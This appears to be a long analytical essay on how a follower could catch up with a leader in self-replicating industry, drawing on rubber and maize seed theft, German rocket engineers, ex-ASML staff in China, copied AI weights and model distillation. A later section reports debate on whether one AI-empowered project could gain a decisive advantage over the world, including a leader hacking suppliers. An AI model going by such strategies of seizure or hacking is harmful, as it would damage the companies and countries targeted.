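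In 1876 the English planter Henry Wickham took about 70,000 rubber seeds from Brazil to Kew Gardens in London. Fewer than 3,000 sprouted. Kew sent most of the seedlings to Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, and 22 reached Singapore the following year. Very little happened for almost twenty years, because planters preferred coffee and nobody had a good way to tap the trees repeatedly without damaging them. Henry Ridley, who ran the Singapore botanic garden, worked out a method in the 1890s. Commercial planting in Malaya began in the mid-1890s, and Asian plantations overtook Brazil's wild rubber in about 1913, 37 years after Wickham's voyage.

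This delay occurred because the planters lacked a harvesting method and a reason to plant. The trees' rate of reproduction cannot explain it, since even if their number had doubled only every two years, 2,000 seedlings would have become about two million trees in twenty years. A follower that captured a seed factory could likewise lose years because it had no workable plan for running it.

The maize case is the most recent and the closest to industrial espionage. Farmers plant hybrid maize, which seed companies produce by crossing two inbred lines. Breeders make each line by self-pollinating plants for many generations until the offspring are nearly identical. The hybrid yields far more than either parent, but it doesn't pass on its exact genetic makeup. If the parents differ at ten genes that are inherited independently, every hybrid plant carries both versions of all ten, but only one in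 1,024 of its offspring does, so the next crop is uneven and yields less.

Mo Hailong, who worked for a Chinese agricultural company, and several accomplices collected inbred seed from American fields. He later pleaded guilty in the United States to conspiring to steal trade secrets. The thieves could have bought the hybrids, which were already on sale to farmers, but they wanted the inbred parents because a company with both parent lines can produce the hybrid every year. It would still need land, workers to control the pollination, and several seasons of trials to see whether the hybrid suited Chinese conditions. Investigators broke up the scheme, so the case doesn't show how long commercial production would have taken.

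### Where a seed factory differs from a seed

A rubber tree has full closure, meaning that it makes every part of itself, using only air, water, soil and sunlight. A silkworm does too, as long as someone supplies mulberry leaves. An early seed factory would lack full closure, so a captured one would stop growing when it ran out of vitamin parts, the components it cannot make itself. In that period, the better comparison is the B-29, which the Soviet Union could copy only by finding its own source of parts, including tyres.

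A self-replicating factory is also much larger than a silkworm egg, which weighs less than a milligram and contains everything needed to make a silkworm. In the 1980 NASA design, the smallest thing that can copy itself is the whole 100-tonne factory. Stealing one of its mining robots would give the follower a pattern only for that robot. To get a replicator, the follower would have to seize every section of the factory, or take most of them and build the rest. A smaller factory would be easier to capture but would need time to grow. At the 10 tonnes Ellery proposed, it would take a little over three doublings to reach 100 tonnes, so the follower would lose more than three years of growth.

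A large seizure would also be hard to hide. Brazil still had its rubber trees after Wickham left, and a company still has its files after someone copies them, but a leader that loses 100 of its 1,600 tonnes of machines will notice, and may retaliate or try to disable the stolen machines. But seizing machines also shrinks the leader's industry as it enlarges the follower's, which copying files cannot do. If the follower took 800 of the 1,600 tonnes, the two industries would be equal that day. Taking half of another country's space industry would be an act of war, so only a follower prepared to fight a war could do this.

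The new site may not suit the machine. Chinese tea struggled in Assam, and a lunar refinery designed for the iron-rich soil of the dark plains might do badly in the pale highlands, which have much less iron. A follower that used the factory where it stood would avoid this problem but would have to defend the site. A move can also help. In South America, a fungus called leaf blight kills rubber trees planted close together, and it helped ruin Henry Ford's Brazilian plantations. The disease did not travel to Asia with Wickham's seeds, so planters there could grow the trees in dense rows.

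Machines may also copy themselves less accurately with each generation. A factory has to check its products against gauges, and if each copy makes its gauges from its parent's, small errors can build up. An error of a hundredth of a millimetre per generation in the same direction becomes a tenth of a millimetre after ten generations, enough to ruin a close-fitting bearing. The leader may avoid this by sending fresh reference gauges from Earth, which the follower would not have. The leader may also have fitted locks that stop the machines from reproducing.

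### Testing a captured unit

The Soviet engineers had three flyable bombers, so they could take one apart and still have one to fly. A follower with a single seed would have to choose between running it and dismantling it. Since the machine copies itself, running it first is usually better. Dismantling it immediately would leave the follower with no industry. After four doublings, the follower could take apart one of its 16 units and lose only a sixteenth of its capacity, a setback of about five weeks. If the seed is already failing, however, the follower should dismantle it first to record how it works while it still can.

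The decisive test is whether the captured unit's copy can make another copy. The first copy is weaker evidence, because the original may have built it using spare parts, fresh gauges or a stock of chips that it came with. If the copy makes a third unit using only supplies that the follower can replace, the follower has a working replicator. With a one-year doubling time, this test takes two years, but several signs should appear much sooner.

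| What to check | The unit is probably useful if | It is probably useless as a replicator if |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | It has every section, from mining to final assembly | A machine that makes essential parts stayed behind |
| Control | The follower can restart it and change its instructions | It needs regular permission from the leader's computers |
| Imported parts | Other suppliers sell them, or the stock covers several doublings | Only the leader makes one of them |
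| Local soil | Trial batches give metal of the right quality | The refinery clogs or produces weak alloys |
| Repairs | The follower's staff can find and fix a fault without help | The first unfamiliar fault stops production |
| Accuracy | New gauges agree with an independent standard | Each set of gauges is further off than the last |

A unit that fails these tests can still serve as a pattern, as the B-29s did. The follower should therefore start preparing to copy the machine by conventional means on the day it captures it, while also trying to make it run. Suppose it spends two years trying to run the captured seed, gives up, and only then begins a four-year copying programme. Its industry starts in year ten and faces a 1,024-fold lead. If it had pursued both efforts at once, it would have started in year eight and faced a 256-fold lead, though the copying programme might have turned out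 unnecessary.

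## Judging what hired engineers bring: the German rocket specialists after 1945

A follower can have the leader's files, or even one of its machines, and still have nobody who can work out why production has stopped. The leader's engineers probably could, and hiring them would bring in skills that no file contains. The closest historical test came after the Second World War, when four countries each recruited some of the engineers behind the same German rocket and got very different results.

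The rocket was the V-2, a ballistic missile that its designers called the A-4. It carried about a tonne of explosive some 300 kilometres. War on the Rocks describes Germany as years ahead of all its opponents in this field. The table's figures for specialists are approximate because historians count technicians and short-term staff differently.

| Host | German rocket specialists | Hardware and papers | First V-2 launch | First satellite on its own rocket |
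|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | About 120 at first | Parts for about 100 V-2s and some 14 tonnes of papers | April 1946 | 1958 |
| Soviet Union | Hundreds in Germany, then fewer than 200 at its main missile institute | Leftover parts and factory equipment, and drawings that the Germans had to reconstruct | October 1947 | 1957 |
| France | Perhaps 100 | A few parts and incomplete papers | None | 1965 |
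| Britain | Hundreds for a few months, then about a dozen | Parts for several missiles | October 1945 | 1971 |

Of the four host countries, Britain was the first to launch a V-2 but the last to launch a satellite. France never launched a V-2, yet it reached orbit six years before Britain. Early access to the Germans and their missiles evidently mattered less than what the host country did with them afterwards.

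### The American team that stayed together

The United States got Wernher von Braun, who had led the V-2's development, and most of his senior colleagues. The recruitment began in July 1945 as Project Overcast and became Project Paperclip in March 1946, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Project Paperclip*. *What Was Operation Paperclip?* reports that it eventually brought over roughly 1,600 scientists. The rocket engineers were a small part of that total.

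According to Physics Today's *Physicists as reparations*, the United States hired German specialists to catch up in fields where it was behind and to keep the specialists away from the Soviet Union. The second motive became the main one as relations worsened. A host that hires people mainly to deny them to a rival has no urgent need to give them work, and for several years the Army gave von Braun's team little to do. At Fort Bliss in Texas, they helped American crews fire V-2s from the New Mexico desert and taught what they knew. They felt underused, according to Weapons and Warfare, a military history blog.

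In 1950 the Army moved the team to Huntsville, Alabama, to develop the Redstone, which War on the Rocks calls the first American ballistic missile. It first flew in 1953, eight years after the German specialists surrendered to American troops. The team could probably have built it sooner, but the Army had little money for long-range missiles until the Korean War. If a follower hired the leader's engineers and left them idle for five years, a leader that doubled in size every year would grow another 32-fold in that time.

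When the team did launch a satellite, Explorer 1, much of the hardware came from Americans. The first stage was a stretched Redstone with an engine from North American Aviation, and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory supplied the upper stages and the satellite. The U.S. Army's *German Story Lives On In Space Success* puts von Braun's team at 4,700 Germans and Americans, so the original Germans were only a few percent. But they held many of the senior posts, and they stayed together. When the Army's space work passed to NASA in 1960, each member could choose whether to go, and all of them went, according to NASA Earth Observatory.

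The historian Brian Crim considers the German rocket specialists more valuable than the shiploads of equipment and hidden documents the Americans also took (*Wernher von Braun’s “Rocket Team” and America’s Military-Industrial Complex*, Library of Social Science). About 90 percent of them stayed in the United States, so their skills remained available for the larger rockets of the 1960s.

### Why the Soviet Union sent its Germans home

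The Soviet Union started with fewer senior people but at first got more out of them. It recruited Helmut Gröttrup, a guidance specialist from Peenemünde, the Baltic research centre where Germany developed the V-2. His first job was to write a detailed report on the work there, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Rest of the Rocket Scientists*. He then ran a group of hundreds of Germans who reconstructed the full set of V-2 drawings and restarted production, which was yielding flightworthy missiles in 1946.

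The Soviet engineers learned mostly by taking part in the work. RussianSpaceWeb's *German A-4 team in Moscow* describes it as remarkable that Stalin, who was obsessed with secrecy, let hundreds of Soviet specialists travel to Germany, some of them recently released from labour camps. They spent more than a year alongside people who had built the A-4 missile, in the country where most of its suppliers were.

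This arrangement ended in the early hours of 22 October 1946, when Soviet troops put close to 7,000 people, including families, on 92 trains to the Soviet Union, according to the foreword to *Gorodomlya Island*, the memoir of Albring, one of the deported specialists. The specialists came from several industries, and only a minority worked on rockets. Many of the rocket engineers went to a guarded camp on Gorodomlya, an island in a lake north-west of Moscow.

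The Germans were still useful for a while. In the autumn of 1947 a joint team fired eleven V-2s from Kapustin Yar, on the steppe near the Caspian Sea. The Soviet engineers had the drawings and the missile, but Boris Chertok, a Soviet guidance engineer who was there, recalled that early rockets flew far off course until two of the Germans traced the fault to vibration upsetting the guidance signals and suggested an electrical filter.

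The R-1, a V-2 built in Soviet factories, first flew successfully in October 1948. By then materials had become a bigger problem than design. Chertok wrote that the V-2 used 86 kinds of steel and that Soviet industry could supply equivalents for only 32. German rocket designers could explain what each steel had to do but could not make it.

After 1947 the Soviet authorities involved the Germans less and less in the real programme. Gröttrup's group designed a missile with about twice the V-2's range. Soviet experts reviewed the design at length, but nobody built the missile. Sergei Korolev, the chief Soviet designer, was already developing his own missile for the same range. The Germans could not see Soviet test results, so they could not tell whether their later ideas were still relevant.

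The Soviet government isolated the German specialists partly because its missiles were meant to carry nuclear weapons, and people who might go home could take the details with them. The government also wanted Soviet engineers to run the programme, and Korolev did not want to share it with a rival team. Most of the Germans returned home between 1950 and 1953. After years of isolation, they knew little about the newest Soviet work, and Western intelligence officers who questioned them learned mainly about older projects.

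The Soviet Union could do without the German specialists because it had already learned what it most needed. It had designers who had worked on rockets before the war, a government willing to spend heavily, and factories with experience building the R-1. The rocket that launched Sputnik in 1957 also differed greatly from the V-2. It burned kerosene instead of alcohol, and it had four boosters around a central core, with each main engine feeding four combustion chambers.

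Two decisions unrelated to the Germans also helped the Soviet Union reach orbit first. Soviet planners had asked for a missile that could carry a very heavy warhead, so the rocket had plenty of power to launch a satellite. The American government chose a Navy rocket, Vanguard, for its first satellite instead of the Army's proposal. In September 1956, von Braun's Army team flew a rocket whose top stage was deliberately inactive. With a working top stage, it might have put a small satellite in orbit a year before Sputnik. The Soviet success is therefore poor evidence that hired engineers are useless.

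### What France and Britain did with theirs

France had little V-2 hardware, but it gave the Germans it hired steady work at a government laboratory in Vernon, Normandy. They began with a larger version of the V-2, which the government soon cancelled, and then worked on Véronique, a small research rocket that began flying from Algeria in 1952. One of the Germans, Karl-Heinz Bringer, designed its engine. He stayed for decades, and the engines of the first Ariane rocket, which flew in 1979, derived from his work. France took longer than the United States and the Soviet Union, but it ended up with its own rocket industry.

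Britain had German crews launch three V-2s from the North Sea coast in October 1945, mainly to record how they did it. It then let most of the crew members go, many to the Americans. About a dozen German rocket specialists later worked on engines in Britain, mainly at a research site at Westcott. Britain was short of money, and its government repeatedly started rocket projects and cancelled them. When it wanted a large missile in the 1950s, it based the engines on an American design. Britain launched only one satellite on its own rocket, after the government had already cancelled the rocket.

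Historians disagree about how much each superpower gained from the Germans, and there may be no single answer. The Americans gained more, and for longer, because von Braun's team still held senior posts when NASA was building Moon rockets. Michael Neufeld, a historian at the National Air and Space Museum whose work includes *Overcast, Paperclip, Osoaviakhim* (2013), considers that the Americans took the best technical group overall. Siddiqi concludes in *Challenge to Apollo* (2000) that Korolev's engineers made very little use of German expertise after 1947. Earlier German help still shortened the time they needed to master the V-2 and gave them a base for their own designs.

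The Soviet case is the more encouraging for a latecomer to self-replicating industry. It suggests that the latecomer might need the leader's engineers for only two or three years, provided that its own people work beside them and can then continue alone.

### What the Allies got from documents alone

Rockets were a small part of the technology the Allies wanted from Germany, which also included chemicals, precision optics, watches, car engines and toys. The historian Douglas O'Reagan calls this effort the largest attempt at technology transfer in history. American teams screened about 3 billion pages in German factories and research institutes, and turned tens of millions of them into reports for sale to companies. Britain sent hundreds of investigators.

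O'Reagan found that reports alone were repeatedly not enough for the Allies, even though they controlled Germany and could read whatever they liked. Getting a technology to work usually meant working closely with Germans for a sustained period. He quotes the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer's 1948 remark that "the best way to send information is to wrap it up in a person."

The comparison between countries also suggests that personal contact helps. In an interview with CHSTM, a consortium for the history of science, O'Reagan describes the French effort as fruitful and the American and British reports as relatively ineffective. France had placed its investigators inside German institutes in its occupation zone, so they had more contact with the staff. The three countries had different industries and needs, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of personal contact. But it agrees with the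 laser and sapphire studies, in which laboratories struggled to learn a new technique from written accounts.

West Germany was again an economic and scientific power within a decade, even though its industry had lost some experts and let foreigners read its files. The contacts sometimes turned into business relationships that benefited both sides. A leader in replicating industry would similarly keep its factories and most of its staff after a few engineers left, so hiring helps the follower much more than it hurts the leader.

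### How émigré chemists changed American invention

Case histories like these cannot measure how much a group of experts adds. Economists have come closer by studying the Jewish chemists who fled Nazi Germany and Austria. *German Jewish émigrés and US invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2014) compares American patents in the émigrés' research fields with those in the fields of German chemists who had stayed behind. If both sets of fields had been growing for the same reasons, the difference should show what the émigrés added. The paper counts only patents by American inventors, so the result does not simply reflect the émigrés' own inventions.

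Patenting rose by 31 percent in the émigrés' fields and stayed high into the 1950s, according to NBER's *German-Jewish Émigrés and Innovation in the United States* (2014). The émigrés might have chosen fields that were about to grow in America anyway, so Moser and colleagues used the fields in which dismissed chemists had been working before 1933. The Nazis dismissed these chemists because of who they were, regardless of their fields' prospects in the United States. The increase was still substantial in this test.

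Data on individual inventors showed that the émigrés mainly attracted new people to their fields and did little to make existing inventors more productive. Attracting newcomers takes years, and the experts have to teach, publish or at least work with them. A follower that kept its recruits in a closed laboratory would lose part of this benefit unless it also assigned them students.

The figure does not translate directly into years saved on a seed factory, because patent counts measure invention and a follower mostly wants to reproduce what the leader has already invented. The study covers chemistry because chemists patent most of what they invent. The Cato Institute's *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* explains that émigré physicists, including those who worked on the atomic bomb, produced knowledge that was often classified and rarely patented. A replicator programme would probably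 be secret too.

### Former ASML engineers in China

The closest parallel today involves the machines that print the most advanced microchips. They use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells them. Export controls have kept them out of China. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen that included former ASML engineers had built a prototype by reverse-engineering ASML's machines. The report, published in Daily Sabah as *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025), relied largely on two unnamed people who knew the project.

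According to these sources, the prototype was complete in early 2025, filled nearly a whole factory floor and produced EUV light, but had not made a working chip. The recruits included recently retired engineers born in China, who knew the technology and had fewer obligations after leaving the company. At least some worked under false names. The wider recruitment drive, which began in 2019, offered signing bonuses starting at 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). The sources said reverse-engineering the machines would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans.

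The project also tries to make the veterans' skill usable by others. About 100 recent graduates take components apart and reassemble them while a camera at each desk records their work, and those who succeed get a bonus. If this works, the project will depend less on the veterans, much as Soviet engineers came to depend less on Gröttrup's group.

The Chinese machine's weakest point is its optics. EUV machines focus light with extremely precise mirrors that the German company Zeiss makes for ASML, and the Chinese team has struggled to obtain anything comparable. An ASML engineer may know exactly what such a mirror has to do without knowing how to polish one. Jacobs argues more broadly in *The myth of China's stolen EUV machine meets reality* that the know-how is spread across thousands of suppliers and research partners. Jacobs also describes the Chinese machine as a nonfunctional patchwork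 of salvaged parts. This conflicts with the Reuters account, though both agree that the machine has made no chips.

No one had yet reported a working chip in October 2026, according to The Tribune's *Experts see political signaling behind China's EUV claims*. The government's target is 2028, but people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in South Korea, thinks China could demonstrate a single machine but is unlikely to have one suitable for mass production within a decade. He said in The Korea Herald's *Why China's EUV ambitions are unlikely this decade* that Nikon and Canon, which once dominated chip-printing equipment, never mastered EUV.

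A separate Chinese start-up, Langdao Silex, showed a light source that month with a claimed output of 15 watts, but commercial machines need roughly 500. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* compares this with early Western sources from 2007 to 2012, but warns that the start-up probably measured its output at a more favorable point. China has had more success with the previous generation of machines, which use deep ultraviolet light. China began mass-producing an advanced type of these machines in July 2026, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026).

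ASML built its first EUV prototype in 2001, and the first commercial chips made with its EUV machines appeared 18 years later, in 2019. If the Shenzhen machine makes a chip in 2030, it will have gone from prototype to chip in only five years, although a test chip is much easier to make than a commercial one. The recruits may be saving a lot of time. But 2030 would still be 11 years after the first commercial EUV chips, and in an industry that doubled every year, an 11-year head start would make the leader about 2,000 times larger than the latecomer.

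### What to ask before hiring the leader's engineers

A follower should first find out how many people it would need. Most of the knowledge behind the V-2 was at Peenemünde, so a group of about 120 could cover nearly all of it, whereas the knowledge behind an EUV machine is divided among many companies. The difference matters because one missing specialist can delay everyone else. If a follower has an 80 percent chance of recruiting each expert, its chance of getting them all is about 51 percent when it needs three and about 11 percent when it needs ten.

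A seed factory could resemble either case. If the leader's suppliers developed its furnaces, motors and chip-making equipment separately, the experts would be scattered among them. But as the industry approaches full closure, it makes more of these things itself, so the leader's own staff would have to understand more of the processes. A fairly small group who have seen every production loop fail and fixed it could then hold the closure know-how, and they would be the best people to hire.

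A group of hired engineers is worth more if it moves together. Von Braun's engineers already knew whom to ask about a pump or a gyroscope, and they kept that advantage when they changed employers twice. The Shenzhen project has had to recruit individuals over several years and make them use false names with former colleagues. A leader would notice if forty senior engineers resigned in the same month. Hiring them one at a time is easier to hide, but the first recruits might wait years for someone who knows the missing part of the process.

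As with stolen drawings, the host needs industries that can use what the engineers know. Kurt Tank, a leading German aircraft designer, took a team to Argentina after the war and built a jet fighter that flew in 1950, but the country completed only five prototypes. He then went to India, where his next fighter entered production but remained underpowered because India could neither make nor buy a suitable engine.

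Finally, the engineers' knowledge starts to go out of date when they leave, which matters more for some jobs than others. To build its first seed on Earth, a follower needs people who remember how the leader built its own, so a retired engineer may be more useful than a current one. Keeping pace afterwards is harder. If the recruits know how to build an industry that doubles every 12 months, but the leader has since cut its doubling time to nine, the ratio of the leader's industry to the follower's will double every three years. The follower would then have to keep hiring, or have enough good engineers of its own to make the later improvements itself.

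## Copied AI systems and the speed of imitation

Hired engineers are slow to recruit, and their knowledge starts to age when they leave. A follower might avoid both problems if AI systems did the leader's engineering. A trained AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone with the file and suitable computers can run it. If the leader had trained its model on thousands of factory repairs, the weights could hold skills that nobody had written down, such as telling from the sound of a casting machine that a mould is about to crack. The follower could then acquire this tacit knowledge by copying the file instead of hiring a person who had it.

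Copying an AI model also makes it easier to assemble a complete team. A follower that hires people can easily lack a specialist it needs, but one model might cover every field, and the follower could run as many copies as its computers allowed.

But the copied weights would not include data that the model looked up only when it needed it. In the leader's plant, this could include sensor readings, maintenance logs and the current settings of thousands of machines. The copy might be able to tune a lunar refinery in general, but it would lack the settings that finally made the leader's refinery work. The follower would also need chips to run the model, and these are among the hardest parts to make.

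Faster decisions would shorten only part of the remaining work. Suppose getting the production loops to work takes one year of deciding what to try and two years of waiting for furnaces to heat up, parts to wear out and test runs to finish. A model that made those decisions 100 times as fast as a person would cut the first year to less than four days, but the whole job would still take about two years. The follower could run more tests at once only if it had more furnaces, and it would need the leader's test records to know which tests to skip.

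### Kokotajlo's argument and his correction

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, and Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's essay on whether one country could outgrow the rest, disagree about whether copying could keep up with AI-driven invention. Kokotajlo's *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) starts from another researcher's prediction that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to take over the world.

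Kokotajlo thinks several times in the last 300 years, the strongest country could have defeated the whole world of 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If progress ran 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would give the same advantage as a 30-year lead at the historical pace. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology.

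Leaks, spying and sales normally shrink a technological lead. Kokotajlo argues that leaks and successful spying would not become 10 to 100 times faster, because people and their institutions would still work at human speed. Companies would also face no more pressure to make money quickly by selling their inventions. His example is the Soviet atomic bomb, which came four years after the American one despite spying. Britain tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but he thinks a whole economy leaks far more than a single AI project. He concludes that there is at least a 30 percent chance that one project could gain a decisive advantage, even if AI progress is gradual and many projects take part.

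Kokotajlo later found what he called a "big mistake" in this argument. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explains that he had confused two measures of a lead: the number of ideas only the leader has, and the time a follower needs to reach the leader's present position. If the leader has 30 secret ideas and a follower can discover ten a year, the lead is three years. If AI then lets everybody discover 100 a year, the same 30 ideas give a lead of less than four months, and the leader would need 300 to stay three years ahead.

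He compares the two projects to identical cars accelerating onto a highway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. Suppose most of the acceleration comes from a strong wind blowing on both cars, which represents public research. If the leader makes only 10 percent of its discoveries itself and gets the rest from public work, its lead in time shrinks sharply as everyone speeds up. Kokotajlo wrote in the discussion that his core argument now led to "something close to the opposite conclusion".

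Kokotajlo still believed that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be decisive if the leader could keep it, and that a company doing 30 percent of the important research at the start might be able to keep it. When a reader suggested that leaks would speed up less than technological progress, he agreed that this would help the leader but was unsure whether it would help enough.

His correction is less encouraging for a follower in space industry than for one in AI research, because anybody can use a published discovery, but a lunar factory builds more factories only for its owner. If the leader's and follower's industries double at the same rate, the delay between them stays fixed while the gap in tonnes grows. The follower would also get little help from the leader's experience if the leader had learned to make its production loops work mainly in its own plant and published little about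 it.

### Davidson's reply

The two men returned to the question in 2025, because Davidson's essay treats copying as the main obstacle to one country outgrowing the others. Kokotajlo objected that copiers could not keep up with a country progressing at 100 times the normal rate. Foreign engineers would still need about as long as they do now to reverse-engineer a new product and start producing it, and by then it would be obsolete.

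He also expected leaks to largely stop. Once AI systems did all the secret work, no human would know the secrets, so a rival would have nobody to bribe or hire. He thought the leader could prevent leaks by its AI systems much more easily than leaks by an industry's human workers. A country further ahead in AI would also be harder to hack. If he is right, the methods that worked with German rocket engineers and ASML's retired staff would stop working when the follower most needed them.

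Davidson saw no reason why AI should speed up invention more than copying. A copier can use AI too, and it starts with extra clues, such as the product itself. He accepted that spying and hacking would decline, but thought they were responsible for only a small part of the spread of technology and that selling and publishing mattered more. Forethought's essay gives the example of o1, an OpenAI model that works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI's announcement included a graph showing that the model did better with more computing power, and this alone made similar systems much easier to build. The Chinese company DeepSeek released the first really capable open model of this kind four months after OpenAI's preview, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*

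The two turned out to have been picturing different followers. Davidson's follower had AI about as good as the leader's, while Kokotajlo's had human engineers or much weaker AI. This difference affects how far the follower falls behind. Suppose human engineers need a year to copy a product and the leader progresses at 100 times the normal rate. By the time they finish, the leader has made 100 years of ordinary progress. A follower whose AI copies 20 times as fast as people do needs 18 days, in which the leader makes five years of ordinary progress. If the follower's AI copies 100 times as fast, it needs less than four days and falls only one ordinary year behind, the same gap as if neither side had AI.

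Davidson conceded that in the fastest scenarios, a follower using older AI might be too slow. He estimated that a six-month lead in AI might then be like having 1,000 times as many researchers, who also thought four times as fast and were much smarter. But he expects the burst of AI improvement to level off eventually, after which other countries would get AI roughly as good as the leader's. If industry still had many years of growth ahead, they would have time to catch up.

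Kokotajlo agreed that they might if events happened in that order. He expects the two booms to overlap instead, so that the leader would control more than half of the world's useful industrial capacity before anyone matched its AI. He also thinks the leader would use its advantage to slow its rivals down. Davidson doubted that factories would multiply so quickly. He added that the leader would go faster with help from existing companies such as ASML, which might demand a large share of the gains. Kokotajlo answered that a leader with superb AI could hack ASML, buy it, or win over its staff and suppliers. Davidson replied that such companies keep much of their know-how on machines with no internet connection and in their employees' heads, and that turning to ASML's suppliers would delay the leader by many months.

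Nobody can settle this with present evidence, because both men are predicting what AI far more capable than today's would do. But Davidson's point about offline know-how seems strong, and it also applies to a follower that has copied the leader's model but not its plant data. Kokotajlo is more convincing about leaks, since a lunar factory run by AI might have very few human employees for a rival to recruit.

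### How far behind today's AI developers are

The lag between today's AI developers gives some idea of how fast copying can be when both sides use AI. The usual comparison is between closed models, which their developers keep on computers they control, and open-weight models, which anyone can download. In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January, based on an index that combines many tests. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months.

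The lag may be longer for physical work. Epoch AI also tests how well models reason about photographs of IKEA furniture during assembly. The best score rose from 28 to 80 percent in ten months, and open models were about seven months behind, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. This test is closer to factory work than most AI tests, but a model that can interpret the photographs may still be unable to assemble the furniture.

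In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured a lag of four to seven months between leading open models and the frontier in hacking skills, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The best open model was four months behind on short tasks and almost seven behind on a 32-step simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI considers the second result weaker because it comes from fewer tests, and says that neither result applies to other skills. A follower would still be wise to plan for the longer lag, because running a seed factory means carrying out a very long series of steps correctly.

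The real lags could be longer. *How far behind are open models?* compares public tests with private ones and finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn a four-month lag into one of nearly eight. The lag estimates from private tests may be too high, however, because some testers use outside computing services that may not run the open models at full quality.

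The lag also changes when the leader makes a sudden advance. AISI saw unusually large jumps in hacking ability in two closed models in April 2026, and warned that it could not predict from its figures whether open models would match them. AISI and its American counterpart later tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Kimi K3 did better than earlier open models but was far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

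All these comparisons cover released models. A leader that used its best engineering model only in its own factories would have an extra lead that such tests could not detect.

### Learning from a rival's answers

The lags may be short partly because a developer can learn from a rival's model without having its weights. In distillation, a developer trains a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions, but most leading companies forbid rivals to do it with theirs.

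In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using more than 16 million unauthorised exchanges with its Claude model to improve their own models, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek and other Chinese companies that month, according to Liu's *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (2026). In September it accused Moonshot as well, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026). Google DeepMind also reported theft of intellectual property from its systems but did not say who was responsible, according to Mint's *American labs say China's AI tigers are copycats*.

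Moonshot denied in July that it had built Kimi K3 by distillation and credited the model to its own innovations. The Chinese government rejects the accusations and says American companies do similar things, according to Military Times' *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (2026). The accusers compete with the companies they accuse, and nobody has published a reliable estimate of how many months distillation saves. ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, evidently thought it saved some time, since its founder reportedly banned researchers from distilling rivals' models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result, according to Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*.

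Distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power, according to a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, published by NDTV as *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*. An American analyst therefore went too far in telling Mint that China was "in effect, stealing the weights" of the best models. Distillation can still preserve selected skills in a smaller model that costs less to run. The Chinese government encourages this partly because it wants AI to be cheap enough to use throughout manufacturing.

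A small model with a few skills might suit a lunar factory with limited power and computing, but its builders would have to know in advance which skills it needed. If nobody asked the leader's model about a valve that jams in the cold, the follower's model would probably learn nothing about it. With a copy of the weights, the follower could ask the leader's model about the valve once it jammed. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University also warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs, so a follower that caught up through distillation might find it hard to move ahead.

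The leader could prevent distillation of its factory model by never letting outsiders use it, but this would be harder if the leader wanted income from foreign customers. For example, Forethought expects American AI systems to direct workers in German factories, which would put both the instructions and the new machines in Germany.

### A six-month lag at two growth rates

Suppose the follower has its rockets, power and chips ready, and lacks only the AI to run a seed factory. It gets a copy of that AI six months after the leader's 100-tonne seed starts work, and starts an identical seed the same day. The table shows the result if industry doubles every year, as in the running example, or every month.

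| | Doubling every year | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's doublings in six months | 0.5 | 6 |
| Leader's mass when the follower starts | 141 tonnes | 6,400 tonnes |
| Lead | 1.4-fold | 64-fold |
| Lead if the lag is a year instead | 2-fold | 4,096-fold |
| Effect of each extra month of delay | Lead grows by 6 percent | Lead doubles |

With yearly doubling, the follower could make up the whole delay by landing a 141-tonne seed. With monthly doubling, it would have to land 6,400 tonnes, and each further month of preparation would double that amount. At that rate, even a lag that is short by the standards of past technologies would leave the follower far behind.

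If AI progress later levelled off and the follower got equally good AI, its industry could double as fast as the leader's, but it would still be 64 times smaller. Davidson's argument that followers could catch up works better on Earth, where other countries already own most of the factories and would only need the AI to run them. A follower with a single seed on the Moon has no comparable stock of factories.

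Davidson makes a similar calculation for a company that tries to outgrow the world. It starts with $1 trillion of machines and has nine months before its rivals match its AI, while the rest of the world owns about $400 trillion of productive equipment. If the company's machines double every month, it finishes with $512 trillion and overtakes the rest of the world. If they double every year, it finishes with only about $1.7 trillion. Davidson would bet against monthly doubling immediately after AGI. He later added a note to the essay saying the company's chances were better than he had thought, because AI would be much more capable after a burst of software improvement than when AGI first arrived.

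The six-month figure applies only if everything else is ready. If the follower needed two more years to arrange rockets and power after copying the AI, it would start two and a half years late. If the leader had enough material to keep growing, it would by then be ahead by a factor of nearly 6 with yearly doubling, or about a billion with monthly doubling.

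## Whether a leader would sell seed factories, and what a buyer would get

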